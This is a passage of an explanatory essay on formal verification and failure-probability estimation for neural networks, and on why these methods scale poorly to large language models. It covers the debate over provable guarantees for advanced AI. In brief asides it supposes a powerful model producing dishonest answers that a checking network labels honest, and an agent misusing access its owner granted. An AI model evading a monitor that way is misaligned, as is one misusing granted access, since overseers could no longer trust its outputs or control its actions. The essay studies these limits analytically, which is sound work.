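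The starting sets are often narrow. In the cruise control benchmark, the car's own speed starts between 30 and 30.2. Two tools solved the quadrotor benchmark, one in 33 seconds and the other in almost an hour. The tools solved essentially the same set of problems as in 2025. The controllers in these benchmarks are far smaller than the image networks that verifiers can analyze in isolation.

A closed-loop proof also needs equations for the world outside the network. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique of formal verification in general posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that physics, chemistry and biology "do not have anything like complete symbolic rule sets". A commenter replied that the laws of physics for everyday matter are completely known. Even if so, nobody can verify a flight controller by starting from particle physics, so engineers still have to choose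 a simplified model and justify it.

The commenter's other point is more persuasive. Engineers can design a particular system to be easy to verify, even though the halting problem, which people often cite, implies that no procedure can verify every possible program. In an ARCH-COMP example involving a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2 seconds to verify one trained to be robust.

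### Estimating how often a system fails

Kochenderfer's group also develops probabilistic validation, which estimates or bounds how often a system fails instead of proving that it never does. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that need only a simulator and don't look inside the system, so they can handle large networks and the sensors and software around them. Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Corso and Moss have written a textbook on the subject, *Algorithms for Validation* (2026).

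One approach is to search for failures. Let X be a sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, let c(X) measure how far the system stays from failing, and let p(X) be the probability of X. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes a search that minimizes

c(X) − λ · p(X),

where a larger λ makes the search favor likelier disturbances. Adaptive stress testing is a method of this kind that chooses the disturbances step by step, learning from earlier simulations which choices bring the system closer to a likely failure.

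Kochenderfer and two colleagues stress-tested the taxiing controller and found sequences of image noise that steered the aircraft off the runway. Sydney Katz and colleagues later proved that the same controller would keep the aircraft on the runway. Both results can be right because the proof covers every image the generator can produce, but the generator doesn't produce images with that noise. The stress test searches beyond those images but can't show that it has found every failure.

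Another approach is to estimate the probability of failure. The simplest way is to run many random simulations and count the failures, but this takes too long when failures are rare. Importance sampling speeds this up by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and giving each failure less weight to compensate. If the simulator makes a disturbance 1,000 times as likely as it really is, each failure caused by that disturbance counts as a thousandth of a failure.

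Even a test with no failures gives a bound. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, which is about 3/n. For 1.5 million trials,

p < 3 / 1,500,000 = 2 in a million.

This bound holds for a network of any size, but only if the trials are independent and representative of real use. If pilots start flying in different conditions, the bound no longer applies, whereas a proof still holds for any input in its region, however often that input comes up. The bound also doesn't protect against an attacker, who will pick the failing input on purpose. It also allows some failures. At a rate of 2 in a million, 10 million encounters would lead to 20 collisions on average.

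Bak and Tran's simulations show how a system can pass such a test and still have a fault. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft were closing vertically, and found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch. At that rate, about 93 percent of batches would contain no collisions. The bound of 2 in a million would be correct for encounters drawn this way, since the actual rate is about 5 in 100 million. But a tester would probably never learn that the collisions exist, while the backward search takes about a minute to find one.

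## Why the method does not carry over easily to large language models

Researchers developed exact verification for networks that advise aircraft or label images. Nearly every step a large language model takes to generate text makes verification harder. The model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. It passes the embeddings through the layers of a transformer, the kind of network behind almost all of today's language models, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The model then picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

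### Size

The largest network in the annual verification competition has 138 million parameters, while even small language models have a few billion. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that a few billion parameters is already far more than formal verification tools can usefully handle. His criticism is aimed at AI safety research in general, not Stanford's tools.

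A language model is also likely to have many ReLUs that the bounds leave undecided, because replacing one word changes its whole embedding and the transformer carries that change to every later word.

Hatfield-Dodds also says that conclusions are "completely irrelevant" if they treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. That is too strong for the image classifiers that Jia and Rinard attacked, where rounding mattered only at the limit of what the verifier could prove. But language models often run in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds much more coarsely. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiny network that measures distances in a maze. The network is exact for more than a million steps in 32-bit arithmetic but goes wrong from step 684 in 16-bit arithmetic.

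### Attention

A transformer layer contains ReLUs or similar functions, but it also contains attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it. For the token at position n, the layer computes a query qₙ. For every token up to that point, it computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. In a simplified form, the output is

hₙ = Σ vᵢ · exp(qₙ · kᵢ) / Σ exp(qₙ · kᵢ),

a weighted average of the values in which a token counts for more if its key matches the query.

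Reluplex is complete because a ReLU network has finitely many combinations of ReLU states, and fixing all of them leaves a linear problem that simplex can decide. This argument fails for attention. The query and the keys all depend on the input, so attention multiplies variables by each other and then takes exponentials. The resulting function is curved everywhere, so no finite number of case splits can reduce it to linear problems.

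Bounds still work. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most x and also at most y. Suppose that y = 1 − x. The product x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.25, but the bound x allows it to reach 1, and so does the bound 1 − x. Averaging the two gives

x(1 − x) ≤ 0.5 · x + 0.5 · (1 − x) = 0.5,

which is better but still twice the true maximum. A verifier can split the range of x to get closer, though each piece of the curve remains curved.

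In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) improve on a verifier that always uses the same one of the two bounds. They write the smaller bound as min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y) and replace the ReLU with a line of slope λ, as CROWN does. This gives the mixture (1 − λ)x + λy. They adjust λ for each product until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

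They tested this on ten models that label reviews as positive or negative. Eight had between one and six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. The property to prove was that the label stays the same when one word's embedding moves by at most ε. For the one-layer models, the largest ε they could prove was about the same as with the older method. For six layers it was up to 3.6 times as large, and for TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. The search took an average of 16 minutes for the six-layer models on one of the two datasets, compared with 11 seconds for the older method. The new method is sound but incomplete, meaning that any property it proves does hold, but it can fail to prove some that hold.

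Liu and colleagues also mention an exact method for transformers that use sparsemax, a piecewise linear substitute for the exponentials. The method must solve problems with quadratic constraints, however, and scales less well.

The competition has also included transformers. Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark with two vision transformers, which label small photographs. These networks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, so a language model with 7 billion parameters is roughly 100,000 times as large. The designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. They also replaced layer normalization, which rescales values using their spread in the current input, with batch normalization, which uses fixed numbers after training. The two networks label only about 60 percent of unaltered test images correctly.

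*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the same sizes for this benchmark a year later. Another benchmark has image-generating networks of up to 68 million parameters, some built on vision transformers, but only five input numbers can vary.

### Text

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word can't become slightly different. It either stays or gives way to another word. In a 20-word sentence there are 190 ways to choose two words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 each has 49,999 possible replacements:

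190 · 49,999² ≈ 475 billion variants.

Checking them all would also test the wrong property, because changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change its label. A useful specification must define which changes preserve meaning, and no simple distance measure identifies them.

Verifiers usually work with embeddings because, unlike words, they can vary continuously. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words. A proof about that region can therefore cover infinitely many points that no text produces and still miss a common synonym just outside it.

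The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, instead uses regions built around real sentences. It has two classifiers, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one for medical queries. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasings. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turned each variant into an embedding of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box that contained all the embeddings. Verifiers must then determine whether the classifier mislabels any point in the box.

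Each classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters, which is easily small enough to verify exactly. But the proof starts from the embeddings and doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which could place a new phrasing of the same question outside the verified box. The designers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of a larger model, which is reasonable as long as nobody assumes the proof also covers the larger model.

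Generating text adds another difficulty, because each new token becomes part of the next input. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible answers of ten tokens. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) makes this manageable by keeping only the most probable tokens at each step, until their combined probability reaches a chosen share, such as 90 percent, or their number reaches a maximum. All other tokens go into a single "rest" state, which is not explored. A standard program for analyzing random processes then computes the exact probability of an event within the part that was kept.

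They applied this to BERT, an older language model, and to five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using four short opening phrases. The table shows some of their results.

| Opening phrase | Model | Event | Tokens generated | Probability in the part kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Gemma-2B | closely matches the novel | 5 | 0.06 |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Gemma-7B | closely matches the novel | 5 | 0.33 |
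| "The player won because" | Mistral-7B | leans towards male terms | 5 | 0.0365 |
| "The player won because" | Mistral-7B | leans towards female terms | 5 | 0.0030 |
| "The exam was" | Gemma-7B | positive sentiment | 4 | 0.10 |

These models are far larger than any network in the competition. But the calculation treats the model as a source of probabilities and proves nothing about its weights, and each result holds for only one opening phrase. Each result is also only a lower bound on the true probability. If each of five steps keeps 90 percent of the probability, the total kept can fall to 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the true probability for Gemma-7B and the novel could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.74. A result of zero shows that an event is impossible only if the rest state is empty. Counting the whole rest state as a failure would give a safe upper bound, though often a very loose one. Each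 of the two Mistral-7B results took more than 13 hours to compute.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) looks for a simpler object to analyze in place of the transformer. A weighted automaton has finitely many states and reads a text one token at a time, combining the weights on its transitions into a score. Computer scientists already have algorithms for comparing such automata and checking their properties.

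The translation starts from a single-layer transformer. For a given query, a program can compute attention by reading the tokens in order and updating a running average. (The printed construction divides by the sum of the exponentials twice, but omitting the final division corrects this.) The next step is to fill in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, where each entry is the model's output on the two joined together. If the table has enough regularity, a small automaton can reproduce it. Otherwise, the automaton approximates it, with a bound on the error.

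With a vocabulary of 50,000 and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer, and they name the table's exponential growth as the main barrier. They also designed a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton. A model could pass this test and still fail in rare cases. If the two distributions are 0.02 apart in the measure they use, 1 percent of the model's outputs could be ones the automaton never produces.

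### What to prove about an answer

Even a verifier that could handle any transformer would need a specification, and no formula separates honest answers from dishonest ones, or harmless from harmful. Researchers therefore specify something they can measure. Gross and colleagues count gendered words and compare the output with a protected text. The safeNLP proofs can show that a classifier recognizes the question "are you a robot?" in many phrasings, but not that the chatbot answers it truthfully.

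A second network could label answers as honest or dishonest, much as Sydney Katz and colleagues used a generator in place of a formula for runway images. The proof would then show only that the second network labels the answer honest, and a powerful model might produce dishonest answers that the second network also labels honest.

Some useful properties can be written as exact formulas, such as "never output this password," if that means the literal string. But a few lines of ordinary code can enforce that property by blocking the string in the output, without proving anything about the network.

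### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification will not give strong guarantees about advanced AI in the physical world. He points to the missing rules for physics and biology, and to the difficulty of measuring the world accurately enough for a proof to start from those measurements. He is criticizing people who propose formal verification as a protection against advanced AI, not the Stanford center.

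Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection to a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. As he describes it, machines that synthesize DNA would have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans before making it. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. It would be more realistic to try to prove a weaker specification, such as that the machine's software refuses every sequence on a list of known dangers, but that would not protect against unlisted pathogens.

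Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can't rule out physical failures, but they can bound how likely failures are and limit the damage. He and Tegmark also argue that mathematical proof is a safeguard no AI can defeat, because even a superintelligence can't prove a false theorem. This is true, but a correct theorem about a wrong model of the world offers little protection, because an intelligent adversary would look for the places where the model is wrong.

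Commenters on Dickson's post objected that he conflates different proposals. Proving that a language model will never give a harmful answer is much harder than proving that a small program meets its specification, so an argument against attempting the first proof doesn't necessarily count against attempting the second.

Barrett and Omohundro are both among the authors of one such proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It has three parts:

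- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can also be a bound on the probability of failure.

The taxiing aircraft is a small example. The world model consists of the equations of motion and the image generator, the specification is that the aircraft stays on the runway, and the verifier works out every position the aircraft could reach.

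A Marabou query about a language model would have to contain the whole network, and an UNSAT answer would cover only token probabilities, not what happens when somebody follows the model's advice. Under the proposal, the language model may not need to be verified. The model could suggest a flight plan or design a small controller, and the verifier would check only the plan or the controller.

Hatfield-Dodds replies that this has "just moved it around a bit", since somebody now has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spend the time working out directly which threats they face and why a system would or wouldn't be vulnerable to them. His objection is strongest for a general chatbot, because nobody has a mathematical model of how millions of people will react to its answers. Moving the problem is progress for a controller with known physics, because engineers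 can test equations of motion against measurements and the verifier handles a few hundred neurons instead of billions of parameters.

### Verifying the software that AI writes

A related proposal is to have AI write ordinary software together with a proof that it is correct. This avoids most of the obstacles above. A program has a precise meaning, many programs have precise specifications, and a checker can reject a bad proof without any information about the model that wrote it.

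Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried something close to this, with small networks in place of ordinary programs. They gave written specifications for 30 tasks, such as check digits, routing tables and tax schedules, to the language model Claude Opus 5.5. For each task, the model wrote a program that set a network's weights directly, without training. The researchers proved that 25 of the 30 networks were exact on every input in a stated domain, even with 32-bit rounding. The other five computed taxes and were within 11 cents at every whole-dollar amount tested.

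An earlier network from the same project checks 16-digit card numbers. There are 10¹⁶ possible inputs, but the proof took a tenth of a second because many different opening sequences leave the network in the same internal state, and only 145 states can occur. A large number of inputs is therefore not always an obstacle if the network's structure is simple enough. These networks have a simple structure because most of their weights are small integers or short binary fractions. A trained language model has no such structure that anyone knows how to exploit. The proofs also do not cover Claude itself, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that an ordinary program would be simpler than a network for a rule that stands alone.

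Language models can also write verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, came second in the 2026 competition. Competition queries can expose wrong answers but can't prove that a verifier is sound, so certificates that a separate program can check are especially valuable for verifiers written this way.

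Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety. He expects machine learning to remain better than explicit software at many tasks, so companies would keep using it and the risks would remain. He also doubts that people would stick to AI that only provides tools. Somebody could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and automatically carrying out the answer. Verified software could still limit the damage an agent does, for example by closing security holes it might exploit, but it would not stop an agent from misusing access its owner had given it.

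### The Stanford center's position

The Stanford center's February 2026 overview lists verification and the safety of foundation models (large, general-purpose models, including language models) as separate research areas. This suggests that the center doesn't regard exact verification as its main answer to the risks of language models.

The two areas overlap. Barrett and Haoze Wu, who led the work on Marabou 2.0, co-wrote a 2023 paper on bounds for softmax, the step in attention that turns exponentials into weights. *Clover* (2023), which Barrett also co-wrote, presents a way to check whether code from a language model agrees with its formal annotations and its plain-language description, but it does not verify the model itself.
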